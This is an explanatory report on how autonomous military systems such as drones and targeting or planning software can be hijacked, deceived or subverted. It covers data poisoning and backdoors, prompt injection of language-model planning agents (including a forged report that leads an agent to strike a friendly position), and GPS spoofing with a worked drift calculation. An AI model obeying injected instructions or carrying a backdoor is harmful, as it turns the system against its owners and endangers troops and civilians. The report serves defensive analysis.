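# Turning autonomous military systems against their owners: hacking, deception and persuasion

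## What is an autonomous military system, and where can it be attacked?

An autonomous military system is a machine that, once started, chooses and carries out some actions without a person approving each one. Examples include armed drones, crewless boats, air-defence batteries that can fire by themselves and, increasingly, software used in headquarters to propose targets. Each has an owner, the state or armed force it serves, and an operator, the person or unit that runs or supervises it for the owner.

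An enemy can capture or destroy a machine that acts on its own, just as with a gun, but can also leave it running and change what it does. In a takeover, the machine follows the attacker's commands. Subversion means that it works for the attacker while still appearing to work for its owner. Both start at a point where an outsider can influence the system, such as a sensor, a radio or a file. Security engineers call the full set of these points the system's attack surface.

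### Levels of autonomy

Soldiers call the steps from detecting a target to striking it a "kill chain". The more autonomous a system is, the fewer of those steps a person performs.

In remotely piloted operation, a person steers the machine from a distance. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives onto a target and explodes), came close to this. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators largely flew the drone and gave up control only at the final dive, when onboard guidance could keep following the chosen target even if the data link dropped.

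In human-approved operation, the machine searches for targets but waits for a person's approval before attacking. The US company Anduril builds Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort.

Under human supervision, the machine proceeds unless somebody stops it. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, in service since the 1980s, can work this way. Patriot and its naval counterpart, Aegis, have an automatic mode for raids too large for a human crew to handle. The crew can take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft share the sky. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, by former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work (2021), describes this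 arrangement and traces its lineage to a homing torpedo of 1943.

A fully autonomous weapon needs no human operator after launch. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, finds enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them. A newer example is the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets where radio control is impossible.

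*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons differently, by who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes supervised weapons such as Patriot in its automatic mode. If a person selects the target, the weapon is only semi-autonomous, even if it flies and tracks the target by itself. The person may also select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad to count. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days.

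The level of autonomy is often a choice rather than a fixed property of the hardware. Altius could probably do more on its own than its users allow. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone, says a human operator performs its precision strikes. But a 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya without a data connection to an operator, and analysts still disagree about what it was doing there. An attacker has reason to target the software setting if it alone determines whether a system needs human approval before acting.

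### Software that learns from examples

Patriot and Aegis follow rules that engineers wrote, such as "if the track looks like this, then do that". ARI, a US policy group, stressed in an April 2026 paper that engineers can trace why such a system acted as it did, even after a fatal accident. Much of the newer software uses neural networks to recognise targets instead of written rules.

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. To make one that recognises tanks, engineers collect pictures and have people label what each shows, rather than writing down a definition of a tank. They feed in each picture as a grid of brightness values, which the network multiplies and adds using its weights to produce scores for "tank", "lorry" and "nothing". The weights start out random, so the first scores are random too. A training program compares each score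 with the label, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After enough pictures, the scores are mostly right, even for new pictures, provided they resemble the ones used in training.

ARI illustrates that proviso with a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly over Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, worry that a targeting model trained in forests could misidentify vehicles in a desert. Both failures can happen without an enemy, but an enemy can also search for unfamiliar inputs that make a system give confident wrong answers. And because the system learns its behaviour from examples, an enemy can change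 that behaviour by tampering with them.

A language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. A language-model agent is a program in which such a model reads information, plans and uses tools to carry out a task. The program sends the model the task and some material, the model produces a next step, such as a database search, and the program runs the search and returns the result. This loop repeats until the task is done. The same model therefore processes both the operator's orders and whatever the agent retrieves.

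### What armed forces use in late 2026

Simmons-Edler and colleagues listed 26 military systems with AI or crewless capabilities, from nine countries, and counted 14 of them as deployed. Their public data stop at 2024, so the list is already old.

Target recognition is the most established use. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence feeds and speeds up targeting. At a conference in September, officials said its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, and that it had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. That is roughly 340 targets a day, though the officials did not say what share of the work the software did. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, as Terrill (2026)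 reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The system is also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting, as Edwards (2026) describes in *Cameron Stanley*.

In Ukraine the machines are smaller, and the autonomy comes mostly near the end of the flight. During Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 strikes on airfields deep inside Russia, Ukrainian operators still picked the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the pilot's signal. Dozens of Ukrainian units now use the autonomous Lupynis-10-TFL-1 drone, and Russia also deploys AI-enabled drones, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

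Language models have entered staff and planning work, though the public record here is thinner. ARI relies on press reports that Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, was used in Maven during operations against Iran. Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which agents would plan and carry out multi-step tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds it unclear where such agents would fall under the Pentagon's definitions. The 2023 directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it may well not cover a planning agent. In October the Pentagon also announced a pilot programme that will use AI to manage the classification of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

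The Pentagon wants one headquarters for its scattered drone efforts. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January for sending the president a nominee to lead an Autonomous Warfare Command and 1 October 2027 for the command to reach initial operation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the two officials who signed the memo said that without legislation the defence secretary could delegate the authorities he already has.

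### From factory to target

A small, hypothetical reconnaissance-and-strike drone flies to an area, looks for enemy vehicles, shows an operator what it finds and attacks if the operator agrees. An outsider can influence it at nine points.

The earliest point of attack is the training data, which is collected and labelled, often by different people, months before the airframe exists. Tampering at this stage, known as data poisoning, makes the finished model misbehave. A careful attacker may leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Training data remains exposed after the drone ships. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes that developers keep retraining a model on data from its use in the field. In a war, that means some of the later training images will show scenes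 the enemy arranged.

An attacker can also work through the drone maker's suppliers. The maker buys chips, cameras, radio modules, code and perhaps a ready-made model, and any of these can be altered before they arrive. After the drone is delivered, an attacker can use software updates instead. Updates install new maps, bug fixes and target models by replacing what is on the drone, so a false update that the drone accepts can replace anything stored there. The same update can affect every drone that installs it.

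Before launch, planning software assigns the drone an area, a route and the kinds of vehicle to look for. If that software includes a language-model agent, the agent may read field reports, intercepted messages and web pages, some of them written by the enemy. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in such material so that the agent follows them instead of its operator's. The drone could then be sent to the wrong village even though the drone itself is working correctly.

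Once the drone is in the air, a radio link carries its video home and commands back to it. An enemy can jam the link by drowning out the signal, or try to send the drone commands of its own. Designers have long known that a link allows control but also creates vulnerabilities. One example, described by Work, is LOCAAS, an American munition developed in the years after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt for missile launchers. Pentagon leaders feared it would hit the wrong things during a long search. A data link would have let a person intervene, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities, and the weapon never entered service.

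Satellite navigation is a separate radio input that the operator does not control. The drone calculates its position from signals broadcast by satellites. An attacker can make it calculate the wrong position by spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the drone accepts as real.

Anyone who can get in front of the drone's camera can try to mislead the drone, and passwords don't prevent this. An enemy can use decoys or evasion attacks, which change the model's input so that the model misjudges it, without altering the model itself. An enemy who has watched the drone long enough to predict its reactions can also stage events that trigger them, which is called behavioural manipulation.

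The onboard model that interprets the camera's images is stored as a file of weights. An intruder who can write to that file can change what the drone recognises. An enemy may also be able to copy the file from a wrecked drone and test camouflage against it at leisure.

The last point of attack is the operator's screen. This drone's operator sees the vehicle only as a picture with a box and a label, all of which have come through the points above. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes the operator's final approval a weaker safeguard than it appears.

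Published inventories tend to cover only part of this route, so anyone defending a real drone needs both of the following lists. Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks into eleven types but cover only AI, so they leave out ordinary radio jamming. The Department of Defense's definition of a weapon's failure includes cyber-attack, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys, but does not mention poisoned training data by name.

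### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify the harm from an attack by which of three aims it defeats. Secrecy, usually called confidentiality, means that outsiders cannot learn what they should not, and it fails if an enemy watches the drone's video. Integrity means that data, software and behaviour stay as the owner intended. Availability means that the system works when the owner needs it, which an enemy can prevent by forcing the drone down with jamming.

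Integrity matters most for a machine that might turn on its owner, because a drone whose integrity has failed is still flying and armed, and its operator still trusts it. The damage it can do depends on what it can reach, which may include the owner's own troops. A drone that stops responding is a more limited loss, since the operator usually knows about it and can send another. Secrecy matters here mainly because a stolen model helps an attacker find inputs that fool it.

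Availability still matters. A drone that refused to act whenever anything looked odd would be very hard to turn against its owner, but it would be nearly useless, and an enemy could disable a whole fleet just by making things look odd. The Department of Defense defines minimising failure in a way that excludes this approach, stating that it does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

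## How does attacking a machine differ from attacking a human mind?

An enemy who wants a soldier to change sides has to give that soldier a reason, such as fear, money or a belief. A machine, however, acts on any input that its software accepts as valid, so the attacker has to find such an input and deliver it. That can be harder than dropping leaflets, but an attack that succeeds against one machine may work on every other machine of the same type, which is rarely true of people.

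### Why soldiers may be harder to turn

Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the New America think tank, argued at a 2015 conference on the future of war that a computer would follow an instruction to recode all American systems as Chinese, whereas a person would question it. He called this kind of attack "ultimate co-option", according to Vice's *When the Killer Robots Arrive, They’ll Get Hacked*. He said that cyberwarfare lets an attacker "persuade the target to do something it wouldn't do otherwise", while nobody had ever convinced a bullet or an arrow to change direction in flight. He also gave the example of changing a drone's satellite position, which he said college students had done with relative ease.

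"Persuade" is a metaphor here, because a computer running altered software does not weigh the new instruction against the old one. Singer's claim also assumes that the attacker has already got into the software, which may take most of the effort.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Scharre (2016) argued that people have "some inherent resiliency against hacking" because they can ignore orders that make no sense. Soldiers might dismiss a radio order to attack friendly forces as a clumsy enemy trick, and they can treat target coordinates that match their own base as a mistake. An autonomous system cannot disregard its instructions in this way. A Patriot battery that shot down a friendly aircraft in 2003 had neither the sensors nor the cognitive ability to register what it had done.

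Scharre also tells the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a new warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. Soviet doctrine required him to report the attack to headquarters. Petrov thought a first strike with only five missiles was absurd, and reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in his place would have done whatever it had been programmed to do.

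But no enemy designed the signal that Petrov rejected. Someone trying to fool him would have simulated a more believable attack, just as a competent enemy would send a more believable radio order than "attack friendly forces". Common sense protects people much better against absurd messages than against plausible ones. Engineers can also program a machine to reject absurdities that they foresee, such as coordinates inside its own base. People can also notice absurdities that nobody foresaw, which is a real advantage, though a narrower one than Scharre's examples suggest.

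### Soldiers who changed sides

In *Autonomous weapon systems, asymmetrical warfare, and myths*, the philosopher Klincewicz (2018) argues against fielding autonomous weapons, but he concedes that religions, ideologies and brainwashing can metaphorically "hack" human soldiers too. Armies have run large programmes to do this.

One of the best documented defection programs is Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms"), which South Vietnam began in 1963 with American encouragement. It offered amnesty, and later job training, to members of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Koch (1973), in *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971*, counted more than 194,000 defectors, with a peak of 47,023 in 1969. Processing, retraining and resettling each defector cost $14 in 1963, $250 in 1967 and $350 in 1969. At that rate, the peak year would have cost about $16 million.

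Those totals need some care, because Koch helped to develop the programme and reports continuing efforts to remove inflation from its statistics. They also include political workers, porters and draft dodgers, and only about 60% of the 1969 defectors were military. Most came from the lower ranks, and just 368 that year were North Vietnamese regulars. The defectors' reasons were mainly personal, including hunger, exhaustion, fear of dying in combat and worry about their families. The programme worked best on people with little commitment, and it attracted very few of the senior figures South Vietnam most wanted.

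Some defectors went on to fight their former comrades. American units recruited them as "Kit Carson Scouts", who found mines and weapons caches and identified suspects. The scheme grew from six men in August 1966, five of whom later died in action, to over 2,500 in June 1969.

American forces tried persuasion on a larger scale in the 1991 Gulf War. Between 30 December 1990 and 28 February 1991 they spread 29 million leaflets in more than 100 designs, according to Psywarrior's *Gulf War Leaflets*. The most common theme was surrender. *PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom*, an account from the psychological operations side, credits the campaign with persuading about 44% of the Iraqi army to desert, more than 17,000 soldiers to defect and more than 87,000 to surrender. If leaflets caused every surrender, there was one surrender for about every 330 leaflets.

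The leaflets almost certainly do not deserve all that credit. In March 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Bombing Caused 200,000 Iraqi Troops to Desert, U.S. Estimates* attributed much of the same collapse to air attack, and the Air Force chief of staff said prisoners had described being terrorised by it. Psywarrior's *Gulf War Facts on the Effectiveness of PSYOP* reports that 98% of prisoners had seen or held a leaflet and had done what it encouraged. Because that figure leaves out anyone who read a leaflet and kept fighting, it cannot show how much difference the leaflets made. Most likely, bombing gave soldiers a reason to stop fighting and leaflets told them how to do it safely.

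Britain's Double-Cross System in the Second World War is a closer parallel to subversion than desertion or defection, because deserters and defectors leave their army openly. British intelligence controlled German spies in Britain, who continued to send Germany reports that the British had written or approved. The Viet Cong tried something similar against Chieu Hoi. From 1967 officials found false defectors among the real ones, and by late 1970 there were signs of a coordinated plan in which an agent would "defect", leave the reception centre and join a local militia.

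Klincewicz answers his own objection by arguing that even "hacked" soldiers do not offer an attacker the same lethality or publicity as hacked autonomous weapons. An attacker could turn such a weapon on civilians, on its own base or on a population its owner was trying to win over, or could threaten to do so. Any of these would make headlines around the world. A machine also will not refuse an illegal order to fire on protesters, as a person can.

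Klincewicz's point about refusal carries more weight than his comparison of lethality. He accepts that autonomous weapons are too new for anyone to calculate their risks from past performance, so the comparison is a prediction. His leading example of a small attack with enormous strategic effects is 11 September 2001, which a group of highly motivated people carried out with hijacked airliners. They were not soldiers turned against their own army, but they show that human conviction can produce both mass killing and worldwide publicity. His point about refusal identifies a trade-off. Supporters of autonomous weapons count it as a benefit that machines do not disobey, but this also means that a machine will obey an attacker who manages to give it orders.

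### Comparing the two kinds of attack

The table compares an attack on an ordinary computer-controlled machine with a campaign to turn people. The entries for people draw on the cases above. The entries for machines are based on how the attacks work, because Singer and Scharre offer arguments about machines rather than measurements.

| | Turning people | Turning a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A message they can see or hear, and a chance to act on it | A way into the software or radio link, or a place in front of the sensors |
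| Cost per target | Recurs with each person; $14 to $350 per defector in Vietnam | Mostly the cost of finding a weakness; further machines with the same weakness add little |
| Speed | Weeks to years | Preparation may be long, but the effect can be immediate |
| Copying a success | Partial, because people respond differently | Likely to work wherever the same weakness exists |
| Does the victim notice? | The person usually knows; the army sees desertion but may miss a double agent | The machine may register nothing, and the owner may see normal operation |
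| Reversal | Slow and uncertain | Potentially quick, if the owner finds the tampering and has clean software |

Access is an obstacle in attacking both human minds and machines. Leaflets and broadcasts need no break-in, but a message alone was not enough for a Viet Cong fighter to get away. He lived under close watch in a three-man cell, the penalty for defecting was death, and military operations were often his only chance to escape. In *What Is Information Warfare?*, a 1990s study, the American defence analyst Libicki argued that attacks on machines are only as good as the attacker's intelligence about the other side's systems. The attacker needs to know who talks to whom, over which equipment, and how the whole arrangement behaves under stress. Libicki called this information difficult to collect, although he added that most potential enemies of the United States had bought their systems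 from Western firms.

The difference in speed is also smaller than it looks once preparation is counted. Persuasion campaigns are slow partly because of their own bureaucracy. Delays in approving plans between August 1990 and January 1991 nearly kept psychological operations out of the Gulf War, according to ARSOF History, a US Army special operations publication. But studying an unfamiliar weapon well enough to take it over could easily take as long. The clear difference comes after the preparation, because a soldier who has read a leaflet still has to decide what to do and find a way out, while a machine can act on a false command as soon as it arrives.

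The greatest weakness of machines seems to be that many run identical software. An attacker who finds a flaw in one drone's software has found it in every drone that runs the same version, whereas a propaganda leaflet doesn't affect all its readers in the same way. Libicki made a similar point about commanders. One listens mainly to three trusted aides, another relies on a large staff of analysts and a third prefers to look at the data himself, so the same attack on their information would affect each headquarters differently. This variety gives an army some protection against a single attack working on everyone at once.

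But persuasion can also spread, because people who have changed sides can recruit others. South Vietnam sent former Viet Cong back into contested villages in armed propaganda teams, which had about 5,400 members in 1970. One American adviser called the teams the programme's most effective way of winning defectors. They also had to be housed, paid and protected, which is one reason the cost of turning each person does not fall towards zero as the numbers grow. Koch still concluded that getting an insurgent to surrender was harder than killing him but much cheaper.

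A person who takes a bribe knows it and may let it show. Koch thought genuine defectors were among the best people to spot false ones in the same centre, because they did not want an infiltrator among them. The owner of a suspect machine has nobody to question and has to look for evidence in its software, records and behaviour, all of which may look normal after an attack.

A compromised machine is easier to recover than a person who has changed sides. It has no loyalties to win back, so clean software can restore it, although the attacker can return by the same route until somebody closes it, and the repair does not undo a strike. People may stay turned for years. During the Malayan Emergency, the British required surrendered insurgents to carry out tasks that damaged their old movement so badly that going back became difficult. In Vietnam, some officials had feared that defectors would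 rise up when the Viet Cong launched a general offensive. No defector was recorded as rejoining the enemy during that offensive, at Tet in 1968, and many fought to defend the reception centres. Koch found little sign of large-scale returns in other years either, but the government had no effective way of tracking defectors after they left the centres, which weakens this evidence.

### Attacks on code and attacks on meaning

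An attacker can deceive a machine without breaking into it, a possibility that the contrast between soldiers and machines leaves out. Security writers had terms for this well before the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Semantic Attacks*, the security technologist Schneier (2000) described three waves of attack on computer networks, a division he credits to Libicki. Physical attacks damage computers and wires. Syntactic attacks exploit how software operates, for example through a programming flaw or weak encryption. Semantic attacks exploit what the information means and leave the equipment and code alone.

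His main example began on 25 August 2000, when a press-release service called Internet Wire received a forged email, apparently from the company Emulex, announcing that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. Internet Wire published the news without checking it, and several financial news services and websites passed it on. Emulex shares fell from $113 to $43, a loss of $2.54 billion in market value, before the hoax was discovered. The shares recovered within hours.

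The Emulex hoax fooled people first. Staff could have telephoned the company but did not, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on human common sense. But Schneier notes that the investors who lost the most were those with preprogrammed sell orders. The orders were sound and nobody had tampered with them, but the computers sold when the price fell and could not check why it had fallen. For this reason, Schneier thought false information could do more damage to computers than to people. A program usually receives much less information than a person making the same decision would, and it cannot seek the corroboration that people instinctively rely on.

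Writers have used "semantic attack" to mean different things. Schneier mainly meant attacks on how people interpret what they read, and he wrote that "only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people". *Semantic Hacking and Intelligence and Security Informatics* (2003) describes Libicki's category as misinformation that misleads software agents, and uses "cognitive hacking" for attacks on the mind of a computer's user. The 2003 paper's usage is more helpful for weapons because it makes clear that a machine can be deceived directly. A spoofed satellite signal, for example, deceives a receiver that is working correctly.

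Libicki listed semantic attack as a new form of warfare but thought it was too soon to judge how effective it would be. The blog post *Semantic attacks* (2001) quotes his description of a successful attack, in which the system keeps running and everyone believes it is working correctly, but its answers no longer match reality. If anybody notices, the attack has failed. A semantic attack therefore aims at the same outcome as a double agent, and it can be harder to trace than an attack that alters software because it leaves no altered software to find.

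David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied much the same distinction to weapons in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*. Ordinary hacking changes a system's code or data, or extracts information from it. "Passive hacking" changes the surroundings so that the system behaves inappropriately. Danks expected that complex systems would almost certainly remain open to passive hacking however well their owners secured the computers, and he thought the practical aim should be to make it too much trouble for the enemy. He added that an attacker can also trick the people around a machine into doing something that damages it, as opposed to the more familiar trick of getting them to reveal a password.

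Schneier's line about professionals and Singer's warning about obedient computers can be reconciled, because an attacker will take whichever route is easier. If the machine's software is well defended, the attacker may target its operator or change the scene in front of its camera.

### Computers that read language

An ordinary program keeps its instructions separate from the text it handles. If somebody types an order into the name field of a personnel database, the database stores the order as a name, unless a programming error causes it to run as a command. Libicki considered whether outsiders can feed a system "executable code or parsable text" to be one of the basic questions about its design.

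The distinction between attacking a machine and attacking a human mind largely disappears for a language-model agent, because the model receives both its orders and the material it retrieves as ordinary sentences. An attacker can put instructions in that material without changing any code, and may never touch the owner's network. This attack, called prompt injection, works through the meaning of the text, as a propaganda leaflet does on a soldier.

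The usual tools for protecting messages help only in part. Schneier warned in 2000 that digital signatures and authentication would not solve the problem of semantic attacks. A signature can show which unit sent a report and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether the report is true. It also cannot show that a sentence copied into the report from an intercepted enemy message should be summarised, not obeyed.

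Unlike the computer Singer describes, agents of this kind do not follow every instruction they receive. Developers train language models to decline some requests, so an agent might reject an order to strike its own side. In a footnote, Scharre allowed that future systems with general intelligence could consider the wider context, but warned that they might bring more serious problems. One problem is that such systems can be misled about the context. A false report that the enemy has captured a friendly position might persuade an agent to attack it when a bare order would not, just as it might persuade a human staff officer. Experiments are needed to measure how often this works on a given model.

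An agent can be as easy to reach as a person and nearly as easy to attack in bulk as any other machine. Many headquarters may run the same model, and wording that misleads one copy has a fair chance of misleading the others, though a model does not always respond to the same text in the same way. Iraqi soldiers in 1991 had some protection because they saw the leaflets fall from enemy aircraft and knew who had sent them. An agent may lack that protection, since a forged report in a shared folder may carry no such clue about who wrote it.

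## How can an enemy seize a machine's links, navigation or software?

News reports use the word "hacked" for four different results. An enemy who listens in can see the machine's video or data but cannot change what it does. Denying service means cutting off something the machine needs, usually by jamming its radio link or satellite navigation. Misdirecting means feeding it false information, such as a wrong position, so that its autopilot takes it somewhere its owner did not intend. Taking command means gaining full control of the machine.

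Evidence of one kind of attack is not evidence of the others. A drone that comes down intact in enemy territory may have lost its link, followed a false position signal, obeyed an enemy command or broken down, and it can look much the same in each case. There is good proof of listening in, jamming and spoofing, but little public proof of anyone taking command of an enemy's armed drone in war. American testers, however, have repeatedly taken control of weapon systems through their software.

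### Listening in

A remotely flown drone's radio link usually has an uplink for commands and a downlink for video. Unless the owner has encrypted the downlink, anyone within range needs only an antenna and software that can decode the signal to watch the video. This does not let them send commands to the drone.

In December 2008 American forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from US Predator drones. The Wall Street Journal published the story a year later. Militants had used commercial programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost as little as $25.95, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. One of SkyGrabber's developers said he had written it to intercept music, photos and films that other people were downloading, and had no idea it could pick up drone video.

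The Pentagon had known about the unencrypted downlink since the Bosnian campaign of the 1990s, but assumed local enemies would not know how to exploit it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* rightly objected to the word "hacking" and called the assumption the more worrying part of the story. Fixing the downlink was also harder than it sounds, because adding encryption to a ten-year-old system meant upgrading several of the components that connected the drones to ground control (AFP, *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents*, 2009).

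A captured laptop and official admissions are strong evidence that militants intercepted drone video feeds, but the evidence that they could do nothing more is weaker. Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* cites an anonymous senior defence official who said there was no sign that the militants could jam the aircraft or take control of them. That is still believable, because the known flaw was in the downlink.

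Hackers who only listen in can still do the owner considerable harm. From at least mid-2025 until February 2026, hackers watched Russian drone operators and read their internal chats, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Belarus's cell towers to bomb Ukrainian power plants*. They could see flight paths and missions but could not control the drones. They passed what they saw to Ukraine's forces, which used it to intercept more drones. The hackers also learned from the chats that Russia was routing strike drones through civilian mobile-phone towers in Belarus. This account comes from Ukraine's side of the war, but its acknowledgement that the hackers could not control the drones makes it more credible.

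### How a false signal moves a receiver

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, works by measuring time. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, to get its distance from that satellite. One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. Three spheres meet at two points, and one of those is normally far out in space.

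That would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. Its clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so every distance it measures is wrong by the same amount:

measured range = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

The receiver therefore has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, and needs signals from at least four satellites to solve for them.

Very small timing errors matter because the signals travel at the speed of light, about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second). A signal that arrives one microsecond late makes its satellite seem 300 metres further away. Delaying every signal equally would barely change the calculated position, because the receiver would treat the delay as an error in its own clock. A forger has to shift the signals by different amounts, so that each one arrives when it would if the receiver were at the false position.

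A slow drift in position is harder to notice than a sudden jump. If the false delay on one signal grows by 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) every second, the apparent range grows by 3 metres per second. After five minutes, the delay is 3 microseconds and the range is wrong by 900 metres. If the forger shifts the other signals to match, the receiver's computed position can move by about the same distance.

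If the receiver falsely shows the drone drifting east, the autopilot steers west to compensate. A false drift of 3 metres per second looks like the effect of a light crosswind. In five minutes, a drone cruising at 180 kilometres an hour would cover 15 kilometres and end up 900 metres to one side of its route, an error of about three and a half degrees.

Civil GPS signals can be forged because anyone can receive them and nothing in them proves where they came from, as Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* explains. The real signals are also very faint after travelling some 20,000 kilometres, so a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out or replace them. Encrypted military signals are far harder to forge, but an enemy can still jam them.

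### The drone that came down in Iran

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, a CIA surveillance drone, with only minor damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had first jammed the drone's link to its operators, which put it into an automatic mode that used GPS to fly back to its base in Afghanistan. He said Iran then spoofed the GPS signals so that the drone landed in Iran while its receiver placed it near its base. If he was right, Iran misdirected the drone without taking command of it.

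Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call these claims "highly questionable", because a CIA drone should have been using the encrypted military signals. But they also report a conjecture that if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civil GPS whenever it lost the military signals, Iran could have jammed the military signals and forged the civil ones.

The RQ-170 was certainly captured, but the claim that it was spoofed rests on one interview, given on behalf of a government with a strong motive to boast. A fault in the drone followed by a rough landing could have caused the same damage. Journalists have often cited the case as the first time a state stole a drone by spoofing, but the public evidence is not strong enough to state this as fact.

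### The Texas test

The Iranian affair prompted Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, to ask how hard it would be to spoof a drone that navigated by civil GPS. They tried it on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security.

Their target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone about five feet long and similar to those the police used. They left it unmodified. The drone hovered about 60 feet above a sandy basin while their transmitter stood on a hilltop 620 metres away. The forged signals matched the real ones at first, overpowered them and then indicated a movement that was not happening. The drone moved the opposite way to compensate.

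In the most dramatic runs, the Hornet Mini dropped towards the ground. It measured its height with an altimeter rather than GPS, but its software also used GPS vertical speed, so when the false signal indicated a climb, the autopilot descended. A safety pilot was standing by to rescue it. The example is useful to designers because it shows that a sensor they thought they had excluded from a decision can still influence it indirectly.

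University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* called this the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone by GPS spoofing. The description is deserved, since the team published the set-up, used an unmodified aircraft and repeated the result, but "commandeer" slightly overstates what they achieved. They had short-term control in three dimensions over a hovering drone whose true position they knew. Shepard and colleagues say that crashing a drone with a spoofer is not difficult, but steering it precisely is. To steer it precisely, the attacker has to know its real location to within metres at every moment and estimate where its autopilot is trying to go.

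The team thought a spoofer like theirs was beyond the average anonymous hacker and orders of magnitude harder to build than a jammer. They estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build one from scratch with a year's dedicated work. Their account does not match Singer's remark, reported by Vice, that students had done this sort of thing with relative ease. However, a cheap commercial signal simulator would be enough to confuse a civil drone, and a state at war can hire as many engineers as it needs.

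### Spoofing in the war over Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine now routinely spoof each other's long-range drones. Ukraine mainly targets Shaheds, the one-way attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. By late 2024, many Shaheds were turning up in Belarus. An analyst told Euronews (2024) that a spoofer has to steer a drone off course gradually, because a false position that suddenly put the target behind the drone would be implausible. This could be why the drones drifted into Belarus instead of flying back to Russia.

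On 24 and 25 November 2024, 38 Russian drones entered Belarusian airspace, and Belarus scrambled aircraft. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Uses Electronic Warfare to Redirect Shahed Drones*, a Ukrainian account that draws on the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, reports that nearly half of the Russian drones in one count were "lost" to electronic warfare (jamming, spoofing and related uses of radio), up from 22% in October. "Lost" can mean that a drone crashed or that it flew elsewhere, such as to Belarus, so the figure doesn't show how many drones were redirected.

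In 2025 Russia introduced new antennas, called Kometa, to resist false signals, and the Ukrainian makers of the Lima spoofing system went back to their laboratory to find a way to defeat them, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones*. Any success rate from this contest is likely to be out of date within months.

Russian jamming and spoofing can also send Ukrainian drones into NATO countries, because Ukraine attacks nearby ports and refineries in north-west Russia. In August 2025 a drone carrying explosives came down in an Estonian field. The head of Estonia's security service thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone that Russian GPS jamming and other electronic measures had diverted from targets inside Russia, according to The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025).

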